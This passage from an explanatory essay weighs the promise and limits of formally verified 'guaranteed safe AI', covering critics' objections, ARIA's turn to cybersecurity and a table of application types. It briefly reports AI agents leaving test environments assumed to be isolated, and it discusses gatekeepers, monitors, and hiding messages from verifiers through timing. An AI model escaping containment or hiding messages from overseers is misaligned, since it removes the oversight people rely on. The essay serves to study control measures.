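All of these forms need a world model in which the uncertain part is small or has limited effects. Critics of guaranteed safe AI, the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, doubt that anyone can build such models for the dangers that matter most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the physical world has no complete set of rules. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

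His main example is the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. Their proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 percent of the failure risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent. In the terms used above, the engineers had an excellent bound given A and a large probability that A fails.

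Dickson also thinks that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. He says that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. The model would also need data on the body's initial state, and when scientists at Google mapped one millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. He doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles before AI is already dangerous.

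Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, because the safety specification can contain probabilities. Dickson had allowed that rough estimates of failure rates would be a more reasonable aim, but added that an estimate of one percent for a machine that might produce a dangerous pathogen is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. One percent would be far too high for such a machine, but that is an objection to the size of the number, and it would not apply to a bound of one in a billion.

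Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees doesn't give its exact value, and doesn't need complete data about the starting state. She argues that one could guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by checking every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it overestimates the danger. Ammann concedes that her larger plan for protection against viruses is too hard for current capabilities.

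Hatfield-Dodds is much less hopeful. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that proposals for proofs about biology require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Under Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that overestimates of this kind can be both sound and non-vacuous. Nobody has carried out the virus example, so it doesn't refute him, but the small dosing pump at the waterworks shows that such estimates are possible where a simple physical limit applies.

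Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggested a way to keep biology out of the proof. A safety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine would refuse to make anything else. Engineers would then have to prove only that the machine obeys the list. Assumption A would be that the listed sequences are harmless, which rests on the board's judgement. The drawback is that researchers who needed a new sequence would have to wait for approval.

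Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can check that a proof is valid, but can't easily check that her machine is the one it describes, without hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. He sees no practical way to check this for a chatbot that runs on someone else's computers. He concludes that guarantees would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and hardware that reveals tampering. The buyer then has to trust the hardware, which is another assumption with its own probability of failure.

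The two sides agree more than the tone of the debate suggests. Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and unsuited to chatbots. Dickson expects verification to make cars and drones safer, and thinks it worthwhile for the software that may soon run power plants and water treatment. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach can work, but about powerful general AI when asked why it matters. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together protect a society against unverified AI systems. That is a reason to build these applications, but the unverified systems would still have no harm bound.

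### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

ARIA's programme has moved towards domains where the world model can include less uncertainty, though mainly for other reasons. Dalrymple's 2024 plan was to show that an AI "gatekeeper", which checks proofs about another AI system before that system may act, could be a universal solution for many valuable applications. Its first examples, which included electricity grids, supply chains and mobile networks, were already cyber-physical, meaning that software controls or plans a physical process. ARIA planned to spend £18 million of the programme's £59 million on developing the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need.

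In November 2025 it cancelled that part. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI systems had improved faster than he expected, so the necessary abilities would probably arrive without special funding. The programme would instead broaden its mathematical tools from controlling cyber-physical systems to verifying software and hardware, among other things. He said the programme chose these applications because work on information technology produces results sooner, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly, and because people will need tools to oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks by themselves.

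His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. At the waterworks, such a firewall would support the assumption that nobody outside the plant can send commands to the pump. It would lower that assumption's failure probability in the conditional certificate, but not those of the other assumptions, such as the one about the strength of the chlorine.

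The May 2026 thesis focuses first on cybersecurity. Ammann writes that this is urgent because AI is getting better at attacking computer systems. She adds that AI may also remove the main obstacle to verified software, which is that larger systems have taken far more effort to prove. She reports that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Cyber-physical control comes later, as the tools mature, and the possible applications she lists include water and wastewater operations. For these she describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup, and a certificate for how the three behave together.

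These reasons do not include the tendency of harm bounds over open worlds to be vacuous, and Ammann still wants to extend the methods from exact to imprecise probabilities. But she says that verification may have to shift from correctness to consistency for scientific models of subjects whose causes are uncertain, such as the climate or the economy. A proof of consistency would show that the parts of a model fit together, but not that the model is true.

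### From software to open-ended assistants

The table arranges four kinds of AI application by how much of their surroundings a world model has to leave open.

| Application | What stays open | What could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software | The inputs, including an attacker's | A proof for every input, given working hardware |
| Cyber-physical control | Weather, wear and the people nearby | Physical limits, with a monitor and a fallback |
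| Narrow agent | How other systems and people respond to its permitted actions | Restricted permissions, given that it can't get around them |
| Open-ended assistant | Whatever anyone does with its answers | Limits on its access to other systems, but not on the effects of its words |

Software is the easiest case because its specification can concern the program alone. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that translates code between programming languages. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one, but without certain kinds of security hole. The world model consists of the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. An exclusion proof can cover this whole model, and most of the remaining doubt is about the hardware and about attacks that the description omits.

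In physical control, outcomes depend on the surroundings, but laws of nature and mechanical limits restrict what can happen. Dalrymple and colleagues' design for a self-driving car has a full specification for the conditions that the engineers modelled and a smaller core specification for everything else. Monitors check whether the car is still in the modelled conditions. The backup system relies on a world model with weaker assumptions, so it can still be trusted after the main model has failed. The waterworks is also in this category, as are the conditional and monitored certificates.

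A narrow agent acts through software on systems its developers don't control. Suppose one orders chlorine for the waterworks, and may only choose a quantity and one of three approved suppliers. The worst case over those choices is easy to calculate, however the agent makes them. An even narrower example, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is an agent that can only add proved facts to a mathematical library. In both cases, nearly all the risk is that the agent can affect the world in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had left test environments the companies had assumed were isolated. An engineer who writes a conditional certificate for an agent therefore needs evidence for the probability that isolation fails, and can't treat that probability as negligible just because the agent was designed to be contained.

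An open-ended assistant has no such short list of actions. Dickson points out that its developers can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, and that even a true statement can mislead out of context. A relative bound doesn't help much, because for almost any answer there is some model in which a reader acts on it and causes harm that silence would have avoided. A monitor would have to recognise a harmful answer before anyone read it, and engineers can't test every way readers might use an answer.

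Ammann suggests a way to use a powerful AI system without trusting what it says. If a verifier proves that a solution is correct and unique, the system can only supply that solution or decline to. Its choice then conveys at most one bit of information, too little to hide a dangerous message in a single answer. A commenter noted that the time or energy the system takes to answer could still carry information. The method works only for questions with a single provable answer, which excludes most of what people ask an assistant.

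Developers can still certify the software around an assistant. They might prove that the assistant can't log in to the waterworks without the correct credentials, a kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues consider achievable soon. That certificate would rule out one way of causing a chlorine overdose, but it wouldn't cover an operator who asks the assistant how much chlorine to add and follows a wrong answer.
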